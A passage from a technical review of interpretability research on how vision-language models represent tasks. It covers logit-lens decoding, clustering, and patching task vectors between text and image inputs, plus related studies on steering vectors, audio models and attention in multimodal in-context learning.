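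Luo and colleagues used the three models described in the background section, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards. The two late-fusion models, LLaVA-v1.5 and Idefics2, have 32 layers each and build on the language models Vicuna and Mistral, respectively. Mantis-Fuyu, the early-fusion model, has 36 layers. Only Mantis-Fuyu and Idefics2 can learn from image demonstrations, so only they have image-based vectors. Luo and colleagues did their layer-by-layer analysis on Idefics2, which performed best of the three.

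### Turning an activation into words

An activation in these models is a list of thousands of numbers. To interpret it, Luo and colleagues used the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in *interpreting GPT* (2020). A language model ends its computation by normalizing the last activation and multiplying it by an unembedding matrix $W_U$. This produces one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The logit lens applies the same final step to the activation after an earlier layer $\ell$:

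$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\right)$$

The result is the prediction the model would make if it skipped its remaining layers. The method needs no training. It often works because each layer only adds to the residual stream, so activations tend to keep the same format from layer to layer.

But nothing guarantees this. As nostalgebraist pointed out, a model could rotate its activations at every layer without losing any information, and the lens would then return nonsense. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the lens fails to produce plausible predictions for some models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo.

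### From colon to city

Luo and colleagues ran Idefics2 on 100 different sets of demonstrations for each task and decoded the colon after every layer. For country to capital, they found three phases:

- For about the first 50% of the layers, the top token is "auf", which is what a colon decodes to anywhere in this model.
- For the next 40%, it is a word that describes the task, such as "headquarters" or "cities".
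- In the last 10%, about three layers, it is the name of a city.

The order is the same for text and image demonstrations. "Auf" is a German preposition with no obvious link to a colon. It probably appears because the model uses different matrices for input and output tokens, so the colon's input vector happens to lie near the output vector for "auf".

Luo and colleagues also plotted the phases as smooth curves, which are easy to misread because they compare only three tokens: "auf", one task word such as "capital", and the right answer. Suppose their logits at some layer are 2, 5 and 1. The softmax over the three gives the task word 94%, but if another token in the vocabulary has a logit of 12, the model's actual probability for the task word is below 0.1%. The curves show which of the three tokens is most probable, but only the count of top tokens shows whether any of them is the most probable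 in the whole vocabulary.

Earlier work found similar phases in text models. In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) tracked the top token across the layers of GPT-2 Medium as it named the capital of Poland. The top token was "Poland" at layer 18 and "Warsaw" after layer 19. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024) reports that activations just before an argument in a Python function call are closer to the argument's general role, such as "end", until the final layers, where they approach the specific expression. In the middle layers, the top token was the subject of the question in GPT-2, while in Idefics2 it is the task. These findings are compatible because an activation can represent both the subject and the task, but the lens ranks only one token first.

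Merullo and colleagues also took the feed-forward output that had turned "Poland" into "Warsaw" and inserted it into runs on meaningless text that repeated the name of another country. That country's capital became the top prediction in 21% of cases. The success rate is modest, but it is evidence that the output affects the model's predictions, which decoding alone could not show.

### What text, images and instructions decode to

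For a closer look at the middle phase, Luo and colleagues averaged the activations at a middle layer and decoded the average. These are the top three tokens for each task:

| Task | Text demonstrations | Image demonstrations | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | headquarters, cities, city | headquarters, administr, cities | city, GU, vik |
| Country to currency | currency, currency, dollar | currency, (symbol), currency | (symbols only) |
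| Animal to Latin name | species, genus, habitat | species, genus, mamm | species, genus, (symbol) |
| Animal to young | pup, babies, baby | young, species, scriptstyle | baby, babies, (symbol) |
| Food to color | yellow, pink, green | green, yes, yellow | colors, color, colour |
| Food to flavor | flavor, taste, mild | yes, none, anger | taste, tastes, arom |

For the first three tasks, text and image demonstrations decode to the same top word. Idefics2 could instead have represented image tasks in a separate format that decodes to rare or meaningless tokens. The decoded words are also much cleaner than in older text models. When Hendel and colleagues decoded their French-to-English vector in LLaMA 13B, the top ten tokens included "English" but also "Mason", "immer" and "Santi".

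The text vector for food colors decodes to actual colors, while the instruction vector decodes to the word "color". Demonstrations seem to supply both the task and the range of possible answers, while an instruction supplies mostly the task's name.

Image demonstrations give noisier results, especially for flavor, where none of the top words relates to taste. Luo and colleagues suggest that the extra recognition step causes this. The findings of Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) in *Same Task, Different Circuits* fit this explanation. They asked three newer vision-language models the same questions about images and equivalent texts, such as counting objects in a picture or words in a list. The image tokens came to resemble their text counterparts only in later layers, after much of the image information had already moved to later tokens. Copying the late image activations back into earlier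 layers raised accuracy by an average of 4.6 percentage points and closed about a third of the gap between image and text questions.

How late this happens may depend on the measure. *LatentLens* (2026) describes a method that matches image tokens to words in the context of whole sentences. For a patch showing a church tower, the method gave accurate descriptions at all layers, while the logit lens gave some interpretable words only at a late layer.

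Luo and colleagues infer from the matching phases that text and images may share the whole process of producing an answer. Nikankin and colleagues' results support part of this. They identified the attention heads and neurons that matter most for the image and text versions of a question, and only 18% were the same for both. But performance barely changed when they swapped the components that process the question, or those that generate the answer, between the two versions. Swapping the components that process the image or text itself did no better than using random components. So the later stages do equivalent work with mostly different components. They used single questions without demonstrations, so they didn't test in-context learning directly.

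### Readable vectors and working vectors

A decoded word doesn't show that later layers use the information behind it. For this reason, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, calls the logit lens correlational rather than causal. *PatchLens* adds that later layers may overwrite the top token, and that information the model relies on may never appear as a top token.

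Luo and colleagues' own figures contain an example of each. The instruction vector for currencies decodes to nothing but symbols, yet when they patched it into image queries, Idefics2 named the right currency 22% of the time, compared with 0% without any task information. The image vector for animal young has "young" as its top word, but patching it gave the right answer only 3% of the time. (With the image demonstrations in the prompt, the model managed just 12%.)

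Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, tested the link between reading and steering on 12 tasks in six text-only models. On the country-to-capital task in Llama-3.1-8B, injecting a function vector gave 88% accuracy. Without the vector, the right capital was among the lens's top ten tokens at most 5.6% of the time at any layer, and injecting the vector raised this maximum only to 7.8%. Scoring probably explains part of this gap, because Nadaf counted an answer as right if it appeared anywhere in the first five generated tokens, while the lens covers only the next token.

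Another of Nadaf's results avoids this problem and shows that a vector can work without being readable. Function vectors for past tense and plurals worked more than 90% of the time but decoded to unrelated fragments such as "deo" and "oman". Nadaf's vectors are differences between activations with and without demonstrations, which may be why they are less readable than the full activations that Luo and colleagues decoded.

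This matters most for the first phase in Idefics2. The colon's activation decodes to "auf" for half the network, but task information may build up in it for many layers before it outweighs the colon in the lens.

### Clusters by task

The second piece of evidence doesn't depend on words. Luo and colleagues took 30 activations for each combination of task and modality, all from the same middle layer, and plotted them in two dimensions with t-SNE, which tries to keep neighboring points together. The task vectors clustered by task, whether the demonstrations were text or images. The activations for the tokens of the demonstration inputs (the flags, photographs and names) did not.

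The two food tasks overlapped. Sharing the same foods can't be the whole reason, because the two country tasks also share their inputs. The food tasks may be more alike than naming a capital and naming a currency, since colors and flavors are both short descriptions of a food.

A Greek flag is the same picture whether the answer is Athens or the euro, so there is little reason to expect its tokens to separate the two tasks. This makes the contrast between the inputs and the task vectors less striking. It is more informative that text and image vectors for the same task end up close together even though the tokens they summarize are so different.

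A t-SNE plot alone is weak evidence, though. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) includes an example where the plot shows two clear clusters even though the original points are nearly equidistant. It's safer to measure distances before the projection. Hendel and colleagues did this for their text vectors and found that those for the same task were closer together than those for different tasks. For Idefics2, Luo and colleagues report that vectors from mismatched tasks have an average cosine similarity of 0.58, where 1 means the same direction. A good part of each vector is therefore common to all the tasks, perhaps because it encodes the question-and-answer format.

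Luo and colleagues report that instructions also lead to similar task vectors. For text-only models, however, *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) concludes that instructions and demonstrations don't produce a common function vector and that their mechanisms overlap only partly.

### The best layer for patching

Patching can show whether the vector affects the answer, which clusters and decoded words can't. Luo and colleagues patched vectors from text demonstrations into image queries at each layer in turn. For each model, they kept the layer with the highest average accuracy across the six tasks, using 30 validation examples per task. The best layer was 15 of 32 in LLaVA-v1.5, 16 of 32 in Idefics2 and 23 of 36 in Mantis-Fuyu.

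It makes sense that the peak falls between the first and last layers. Little information from the demonstrations has reached the colon in the first layers. By the last layers, the activation already encodes an answer to some other query, and too few layers remain to work out a new one. The two methods agree in Idefics2, where the peak comes just where the lens switches from "auf" to task words.

Accuracy fell sharply after the peak for the country and animal tasks but leveled out for the two food tasks. Luo and colleagues suspect the difference depends on the number of possible answers. A late activation that already represents "green" will give the right answer for many other foods, but one that represents "Athens" will give the wrong answer for every other flag.

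The late-fusion models peak near the middle and the early-fusion model peaks later, but a single early-fusion model is weak evidence for a rule. Mantis-Fuyu has no separate vision encoder, so its own layers have to do more of the image recognition, which could make the peak come later. Luo and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

The best layer also depends on the kind of intervention. Nadaf's injected vectors for capitals worked best at around layer 6 or 7 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. Patching, unlike injection, discards all the query information accumulated at the colon token by the patched layer. Replacing the colon's activation in Idefics2 works best at layer 16, but the model may start identifying the task well before that layer.

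## Moving a task vector between text and images

The clusters and decoded words in Idefics2 suggest that the model represents a task in much the same way whether the demonstrations are text or images. A more direct test is to make a task vector in one modality and use it on a query in the other, which Luo and colleagues call cross-modal patching. They mostly tested text task vectors on image queries, because people mainly use vision-language models to ask about images.

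### Two runs of the same model

Let $p^t_{\text{txt}}$ be a prompt with five text examples of task $t$, and let $x_{\text{img}}$ be an image query. The model $f$ runs twice:

$$h^t_{\ell,\text{txt}} = f_\ell\left(p^t_{\text{txt}}\right), \qquad y_{\text{img}} = f_{\text{patch}}\left(x_{\text{img}} \mid h^t_{\ell,\text{txt}}\right)$$

The first run makes the vector, and the second applies it to the image.

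Suppose the task for Idefics2 is to name capitals. The first prompt pairs five countries with their capitals, such as Greece with Athens, and ends with another country and an unanswered "A:". The task vector is the activation at that last colon after layer 16. The second prompt contains only "Q:", a picture of the Italian flag, and "A:". After layer 16, the task vector replaces the activation at this prompt's final colon, and the remaining 16 layers run as usual. If the transfer works, the next token is "Rome".

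The second prompt doesn't mention capitals or countries, and Italy isn't among the examples used to compute the vector. Patching overwrites the colon's activation, including its information about the flag, so attention heads in the later layers must retrieve that information again from the image tokens. The vector that guides them comes from a run without images.

Each of the six tasks has 100 test queries. Luo and colleagues count an answer as correct if the first generated token exactly matches the label, and they average the results over three random seeds.

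### Patching compared with prompting

The natural comparison is to put the same five text examples in the prompt, followed by the image. These are the average accuracies on image queries:

| Source of task information | LLaVA-v1.5 | Mantis-Fuyu | Idefics2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Text examples in the prompt | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Image examples in the prompt | – | 0.18 | 0.43 |
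| Vector from image examples | – | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Vector from text examples | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.51 |

A baseline that always gives the most common answer among the examples scores 0.14, so text examples in the prompt help very little. The task vector made from the same examples scores far higher in all three models.

This result is strange because the prompt contains everything that went into the vector. The models process tokens from left to right, so the colons in the text examples carry task information in the prompted run too, but the models don't apply it to the image. A common failure is to caption the picture or repeat the input instead of following the pattern, much as the model does with no examples. Patching avoids this by putting the task information directly where the model forms its answer.

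The large gap between patching and prompting therefore reflects how badly these models handle a switch from text examples to an image query as much as it reflects the quality of the vector. The wording of the template doesn't explain the gap, since Luo and colleagues got similar results with Idefics2's own chat format (0.54 for the vector and 0.15 for the prompt).

Image examples in the prompt are a tougher comparison, since Idefics2 can learn from them. The text vector still wins on average, by 0.51 to 0.43, but one task accounts for the whole lead:

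| Idefics2, image queries | Image examples in the prompt | Vector from text examples |
|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Country to currency | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Animal to Latin name | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Animal to young | 0.12 | 0.62 |
| Food to color | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| Food to flavor | 0.35 | 0.39 |

Without the animal-young task, image examples average 0.49 and the text vector 0.48. That task may be unusually hard to convey with pictures, because a photograph of a dolphin labeled "calf" could be a picture of a calf, while the text pair "Common Dolphin : calf" is unambiguous. So for Idefics2, a single vector made from text is about as good as five image examples in the prompt, and much better when the images are ambiguous.

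### All four directions

Vectors can also go from images to text, or stay within one modality. Luo and colleagues tested every combination:

| Vector made from | Query | LLaVA-v1.5 | Mantis-Fuyu | Idefics2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Text | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.65 |
| Text | Image | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.51 |
| Image | Text | – | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| Image | Image | – | 0.20 | 0.31 |

Transfer works in both directions, but not equally well. Task vectors made from text do better than those made from images on both kinds of query, so the cross-modal vector does better than the same-modality vector on image queries but worse on text queries. On text queries in Idefics2, the cross-modal vector scores 0.42, compared with 0.65 for the vector made from text.

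Changing modality by itself seems to have little effect on performance. In Idefics2, the two same-modality combinations average 0.48 and the two cross-modal ones 0.465. In Mantis-Fuyu, the averages are 0.27 and 0.28. If these models stored text tasks and image tasks in different formats, the cross-modal combinations should be clearly worse. This result is better evidence for a shared task format than the comparison with prompting, because it doesn't depend on how the models handle mixed prompts.

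Accuracy drops when either the examples or the query contain images. Luo and colleagues again point to the extra recognition step, since a model that can't match a flag to its country can't tell which rule the pair illustrates. The same problem affects image queries. In Idefics2, the capital vector made from flags scored 0.81 on country names but only 0.58 on other flags, while the one made from country names scored 0.97 on names and 0.61 on flags.

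Newer models are also less accurate on image queries. *TwinICL* (2026) compares matched text and image versions of the same problems on GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Even when the prompt stated the task and contained no demonstrations, accuracy was lower for images in all ten combinations of model and task. Since the models didn't have to infer the task, the difference must come from recognizing the shapes in the picture, applying the rule to them, or formatting the answer. Demonstrations can add further difficulties, and *Why Multimodal In-Context Learning Lags Behind?* (2026) separates inferring the task from transferring it to the query.

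If recognition is the problem, image examples should help when the text is harder to recognize than the image. Luo and colleagues give a few such cases. In one task, the model must name a company from a description of its logo, such as "a white ghost against a yellow background" for Snapchat. Others use descriptions of cartoon characters and internet memes. In the cases they show, putting text or image examples in the prompt often led to a wrong answer of the right kind, such as the wrong company. Patching a vector made from image examples gave the correct answer. They report no accuracy for these tasks, so the cases illustrate the explanation but don't test it.

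### Vectors from the original language model

LLaVA-v1.5 was built from the text-only model Vicuna, and Idefics2 from the text-only model Mistral, so one can test whether the text-only model's task vectors still work in the vision-language model.

Luo and colleagues gave the same text examples to both members of each pair. The average cosine similarity between the two task vectors was 0.95 for LLaVA-v1.5 and 0.89 for Idefics2, compared with 0.58 for vectors from mismatched tasks. They then took the vector from the language model and patched it into the vision-language model's run on an image query:

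| Vector made in | LLaVA-v1.5 | Idefics2 |
|---|---|---|
| The vision-language model | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| The original language model | 0.37 | 0.52 |

The original model's vectors work at least as well. The one-point difference for Idefics2 is too small to mean much with 100 queries per task. Its accuracy changed in both directions on individual tasks, rising from 0.40 to 0.58 on currencies and falling from 0.62 to 0.55 on animal young. In LLaVA-v1.5, almost all the improvement came from animal young and food flavors.

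This is a demanding test of whether a task vector can be independent of modality, because Vicuna and Mistral learned nothing from pictures and their vectors can't contain anything specific to images. Learning to process images evidently left the way these tasks are represented mostly intact. But inheritance from a text-only model can't fully explain cross-modal transfer, because text vectors also work on image queries in Mantis-Fuyu, an early-fusion model with no text-only predecessor.

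Later studies found that other kinds of vectors computed in a language model also work in a vision-language model built on it. Gan, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*, studied steering vectors, which push a model toward a concept when injected into its activations. For a concept such as spatial relations, they collected sentences that contain a relevant word, like "above". One of their vectors is the mean activation of those words minus the mean activation of the other words in the same sentences. They computed it in the text-only Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models and injected it into the vision-language models built on them, PaliGemma2 and Idefics3.

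On questions about where objects are in a picture, accuracy rose from 76.0% to 83.3% in the smaller PaliGemma2 and from 73.3% to 80.7% in Idefics3. The best of 30 written prompts changed accuracy by only two points either way. Counting improved by at most 3.3 points. All the reported scores are multiples of 1/150, which suggests the test had about 150 questions, so each 7.3-point gain would be 11 more correct answers.

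*Can Linguistic Reasoning Vectors Enhance Multimodal Reasoning Ability?* (2026) describes a similar test of step-by-step reasoning. The model processes a question and its answer twice, once with a written chain of reasoning in between and once without. The average difference in the answer's activations is the reasoning vector. These are the average accuracies over six benchmarks when such vectors, made from text, were injected into two vision-language models:

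| Accuracy (%) | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL2.5-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No vector | 66.6 | 67.8 |
| Four worked examples in the prompt | 67.4 | 68.5 |
| Vector from the vision-language model | 67.5 | 68.3 |
| Vector from the original language model | 68.3 | 69.0 |

The original language model is again the better source. Three of the six benchmarks include images, and the language model's vector raised accuracy on all three in both models, by 0.3 to 2.3 points. The gains from this reasoning vector, which adjusts how a model works through a problem, are much smaller than those from task vectors, which specify the problem to solve. This is partly because the models could already do the benchmark tasks.

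The study also shows that cosine similarity poorly predicts whether a vector will transfer. The reasoning vectors of InternVL2.5 and its language model had an average similarity of 0.866 at matching layers on one math benchmark. For Qwen2.5-VL, the average was only 0.531, yet the language model's vectors improved its average score slightly more.

### Instructions in place of examples

A task vector can come from a written instruction instead of examples. Luo and colleagues ran Idefics2 on an instruction, such as "The capital city of the country:", took the activation at the end of it and patched that activation into image queries. Average accuracy over the six tasks was 0.39, compared with 0.51 when the vector came from five text examples.

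Much of this difference may come from capitalization. Scoring requires an exact match, and an instruction doesn't show how to capitalize the answer. When Luo and colleagues ignored case, the instruction vector did about as well as one made from five examples. Averaging the two kinds of vector worked better still.

To test how much the exact wording matters, they added typos by swapping neighboring letters within words. Average accuracy fell only slightly, but individual tasks changed much more:

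| Letter swaps | Capital | Currency | Latin name | Young | Color | Flavor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| One | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| Two | 0.63 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.35 |

Accuracy on flavors fell by almost three quarters, while accuracy on capitals went up. Each task has only one instruction, so these results could depend heavily on which letters happened to move. They also suggest that the scores without typos would change if someone rephrased the instructions.

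A patched instruction can override a task that is already in the prompt. When the prompt asked one question about an image and the patched vector encoded another, the model tried to answer the second question 36% of the time, compared with 9% when that question was in the system prompt instead.

Luo and colleagues don't report how often the models are right on the six main tasks when the prompt contains the image and the plain instruction. This baseline is important because someone who wanted the capital of the country on a flag would simply ask for it. Without that baseline, the results show that the vector can convey a task, but not that patching is a better way to get answers than asking.

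### Questions about ordinary photographs

The six tasks use clean, typical pictures. To test something closer to normal use, Luo and colleagues chose three questions from VQAv2, a large collection of questions about photographs. Each question comes up for many different images, and each was treated as a task: what kind of food this is, what color the man's shirt is, and what the man is holding. They removed the question from the prompt, so Idefics2 had to infer it from the examples. For the text examples, another model wrote detailed descriptions of the photographs, which served as inputs.

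| Accuracy on image queries | Food | Shirt color | Object held | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image examples in the prompt | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Vector from image examples | 0.49 | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Text examples in the prompt | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Vector from text examples | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

The text vector scores highest on all three questions, but its lead over text examples in the prompt is only 6 points, compared with 33 points on the original tasks. Here, text examples in the prompt work well, even better than image examples. The model's failure to switch from text to images must therefore depend on the kind of text in the examples. A full description of a scene is a closer substitute for a photograph than a single word like "Greece", which may make it easier for the model to continue the pattern when given a photograph.

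Long descriptions also make prompts slower to process and increase memory use, and patching reduces both. With 30 of these examples in the prompt, one run took 2.20 seconds and 20.0 GB of memory. A patched run took 0.20 seconds and 8.2 GB, almost the same as a run on the query alone. Making the vector takes about as much time and memory as one prompted run, so the savings start with the second query. The comparison is for a model that processes all the examples again for every query. Storing the processed examples for reuse would remove much of the difference in time, but not in memory.

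### How far the result reaches

All of these tasks have very short answers, and the main six only require recalling a fact about one recognizable thing. Scoring only the first token makes them even easier. For "Canis lupus", the first token covers at most the genus, so a model can be marked correct without knowing the species. But this rule also marks full-sentence answers such as "The capital is Rome" as wrong, which probably lowers the prompted scores more than the patched ones. A plain caption of the flag, though, would be wrong under any rule. As with text-only task vectors, success on one-token answers doesn't show whether the method can handle tasks with longer or more structured answers.

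The models are also old, with LLaVA-v1.5 dating from 2023 and the other two from 2024. Nobody appears to have repeated the text-to-image experiment on a vision-language model from 2025 or 2026, so it's unclear whether current models still caption the image when the examples before it are text. If they don't, task vectors would lose most of their advantage over text prompts, though they might transfer just as well.

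There is some evidence that what the transfer needs is still present. Fu, Goldberg and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations*, extracted working function vectors in Qwen3-VL-4B, but only from demonstrations that combine images and text. For text alone, *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that transferable vectors in Qwen3 models form mainly at the colon, where Luo and colleagues also looked. In the same study, function vectors did not work in Gemma 3 without demonstrations, so success in one family of models doesn't guarantee it in another.

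### Models that also generate images

In all the experiments by Luo and colleagues, the colon is a text token and the answer is text, even when the query is an image, so the experiments don't test whether their vectors work on image tokens. Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) removed this limitation in *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* by studying three models, UniAR, Emu3.5 and Liquid, that generate both text and images one token at a time with the same weights.

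They used steering vectors for eight concepts, such as happy versus sad and clean versus dirty. For each concept they made 100 pairs of inputs that differ only in that respect. A text pair might be "a person is happy" and "a person is sad", and an image pair is one picture edited in opposite directions. The vector at layer ℓ is the average difference between the activations of the two members:

$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100}\left(h^+_{i,\ell} - h^-_{i,\ell}\right)$$

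They injected the vector into the text or image tokens the model was generating. An AI judge then compared each output with one from a run without the vector and picked the one that showed more of the concept.

To measure transfer, Zeng and colleagues divided the score of the vector from the other modality by the score of the vector from the same modality. A ratio of 1 means the two work equally well. Averaged over models, layers and concepts, the ratio was 1.04 for text vectors on images and 0.68 for image vectors on text. The same calculation on the average accuracies for Idefics2 gives 1.6 and 0.65, so text vectors again transfer better than image vectors.

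The reason may be similar too. In Emu3.5 and Liquid, the vectors made from images were weak even on images, which makes the text vectors look good by comparison. Left versus right was the only concept that failed to transfer in either direction (ratios of 0.08 and 0.01), and in most settings it failed even within one modality. Object size transferred well from text to images (1.12) but poorly from images to text (0.32).

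Some of the vectors had effects that their training pairs didn't specify. A vector for formal versus colloquial language, made only from sentences, changed people's clothing and the style of rooms in generated images. A vector for low image resolution made text shorter and led the model to use words like "blurry". Zeng and colleagues present these as individual examples and didn't measure how often such effects occur.

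They also found that text and image activations occupy separate regions, but some of the differences within each region are roughly parallel. Halfway through UniAR, the mean activation for happy pictures is over ten times closer to the mean for sad pictures than to the mean for happy sentences. Yet the direction from sad to happy is similar in the two modalities, with a cosine similarity of 0.47, while random directions have similarities within about 0.03 of zero.

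A steering vector for happiness isn't a task vector, because it changes a property of the output rather than specifying a rule that connects inputs to outputs. Still, the experiments show that a vector from one modality can directly affect tokens of the other, which patching at a colon token can't show.

### Sound, speech and robot actions

*Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test with sound. The researchers studied three models that take audio and text as input and write text. For each label, such as an angry voice or a barking dog, they found the feed-forward neurons that respond most specifically to recordings with that label, and those that respond most specifically to written descriptions of it. They kept the neurons in both groups.

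They then changed the activity of these neurons while the model listened to a recording with a different label. They calculated the change from text alone, as the difference between the neurons' average activity for descriptions of the two labels. For 42 of 72 combinations of model and label, this made the model give the new label significantly more often than changing random neurons in the same way. With silent recordings, Qwen2.5-Omni gave "happy" as the speaker's emotion 20% of the time without the change and up to 100% with it.

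The effect was significant for 18 of 24 labels in Qwen2.5-Omni, 17 in Audio Flamingo 3 and 7 in DeSTA2.5-Audio. DeSTA2.5-Audio also receives a written transcript of any speech, which may still reveal the original language. The change itself came from text, but choosing the neurons required recordings, so unlike patching a text vector into an image query, this isn't a transfer from text alone.

Lin and colleagues also found that cosine similarity between whole activations barely reflects the connection between audio and text. Whether the audio and text labels matched explained less than 2% of the variation in similarity for emotion, gender and spoken language. The match was much clearer in the overlap between label-specific neurons. Most of an activation has nothing to do with the label, so two activations can be similar for unrelated reasons, or share the label-related part and still differ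 overall.

Researchers studying in-context learning from speech haven't yet patched task vectors. Pouw, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models*, studied SpiritLM, a model that processes both speech and text tokens, on the task of reading a sentence aloud. The model learned the task from one demonstration. They looked for induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to whatever followed it. Of the 50 strongest induction heads for speech and the 50 strongest for text, 25 were the same. Switching off the 50 strongest heads for either modality caused a large drop in performance, and switching off only the 25 specific to speech caused a similar drop. In-context learning in this model therefore depends partly on heads that specialize in one modality, but that doesn't rule out a shared task vector later in the model.

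In robotics, *VLAs are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Instructions* (2025) applies a related idea to vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The method averages the activations of the instruction's tokens over recorded demonstrations of a task. Writing these averages back into the model can reproduce the task, and blending the averages from two tasks can combine their skills. This is only loosely related to Luo and colleagues' transfer of a single vector from text to images, because it uses activations from many tokens and layers, and the task comes from an instruction the robot learned in training. No published work seems to have tested cross-modal patching on video yet.

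## Why image demonstrations often fail to guide the answer

Luo and colleagues got weaker task vectors from image demonstrations than from text ones, even though the two kinds of vector seem to share a format. In *Why Multimodal In-Context Learning Lags Behind?* (2026), Wang and Li looked for where in-context learning fails inside the model. They divide it into two steps. In task mapping construction, the model works out from the demonstrations how inputs relate to answers. In task mapping transfer, it applies that relation to the query. These steps resemble computing a task vector and then applying it, but Wang and Li traced them through attention and didn't extract a vector.

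### An odd-one-out puzzle in words and pictures

Their test is a puzzle about a group of objects in four possible shapes and ten possible colors. Suppose a picture shows mostly red circles, plus one gray circle and one red star. The answer is "gray" if the rule is to find the odd color, and "star" if the rule is to find the odd shape. The model must infer the rule from the demonstrations, whose answers are either all colors or all shapes. A text version describes the objects in a sentence. Wang and Li made 2,000 puzzles, half for each rule, and used 1,000 of them as queries.

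| Accuracy (%) | Text, no demonstrations | Images, no demonstrations | Text, four demonstrations | Images, four demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 38.8 | 45.2 | 88.4 | 63.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 50.0 | 43.6 | 80.5 | 76.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49.4 | 44.6 | 91.4 | 72.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 50.0 | 48.0 | 89.7 | 78.8 |

Without demonstrations, a model that perceived the images perfectly would still have to guess the rule, so it would be right about half the time. All four models come close to that with images, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B does better with images than with text. Poor visual perception is therefore probably not the main cause of its 25-point gap at four demonstrations, but these results don't rule it out. A model could score 50% by always naming the odd color, without being able to find an odd shape, and five images in one prompt may be harder to process than one.

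The gap is smaller in the larger model of each family, falling from 24.8 to 4.3 points in Qwen2.5-VL and from 18.5 to 10.9 in Gemma-3. Part of the change in Qwen2.5-VL comes from the larger model scoring 8 points lower on text than the smaller one.

Wang and Li sorted the wrong answers into two types. In the first, the model follows the wrong rule, such as naming a shape when it should name a color. In the second, it follows the right rule but picks the wrong object. Both errors are more common with images. The first type is surprising because the answers in the demonstrations are plain text. In one example, all four answers are colors and the model still names a shape. It could have avoided this mistake by copying the type of answer, without using the demonstration pictures.

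### Attention in the middle and late layers

To see where the process fails, Wang and Li measured the attention from each demonstration's label to three parts of its picture: the object the label refers to, the object that is odd in the other respect, and the rest. Attention is spread out in early layers, concentrates on the labeled object in middle layers, and spreads out again in late layers. The concentration in middle layers appears whether or not the model answers the query correctly. Wang and Li conclude that the model has constructed the task mapping by then, and that many failures happen afterward.

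The attention peak shows a link between the label and the object, but it doesn't show that the model has inferred the odd-one-out rule. The label "gray" names the only gray object in the picture, so the model could attend to that object by matching the word to the color, without registering that the object is the odd one out. Demonstrations whose labels name the most common color would help separate these two explanations.

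In middle layers, the query's last token, where the model forms its answer, attends very little to the demonstrations' labels or to the objects they refer to. Its attention to them rises only in late layers, when the labels no longer attend to the right objects. On this account, the model represents the rule in its middle layers but attends to the demonstrations too late, so its answer depends mostly on the query image.

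The same pattern appeared in 50 questions about more realistic images, for which Wang and Li marked the relevant regions by hand. In middle layers, labels attended to the relevant region three to nine times as much as to other regions. In Gemma-3-12B, the last token's attention to the demonstrations was around 0.0001 in layers 10 to 20 and around 0.001 from layer 29 on.

The timing alone can't explain the errors, because the last token also attends late in runs that end in a correct answer. Correct runs do, however, show more attention to the relevant regions in late layers. Wang and Li also don't report the same measurement for the text puzzles, so late attention may be just as normal there.

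In Idefics2, the logit lens decodes the final colon to task words from about the middle of the network, even with image demonstrations. This seems hard to explain if the last token hardly attends to the demonstrations until late layers. But task information can also reach the last token through tokens in between, such as the words of the query's question. The few heads that Wang and Li found attending noticeably to the demonstrations may also carry enough task information. In GPT-J, ten of 448 heads were enough to produce a working function vector, and averaging attention over all heads could easily hide so few.

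### Two interventions on attention

Attention patterns alone don't show what causes the answer, so Wang and Li also changed them. In one experiment, they gave every image token the same attention weight. A token that attends to a picture then receives an average of all the picture's patches and can't single out an object. In another, they tried to reinforce transfer by strengthening the last token's attention to the relevant parts of the demonstration pictures.

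| Odd-one-out with images, accuracy (%) | No demonstrations | Four demonstrations | Four, attention flattened | Four, transfer reinforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 45.2 | 69.1 | 45.4 | 70.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 43.6 | 78.5 | 52.2 | 78.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 44.6 | 72.9 | 50.6 | 73.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 48.0 | 78.6 | 0.0 | 79.5 |

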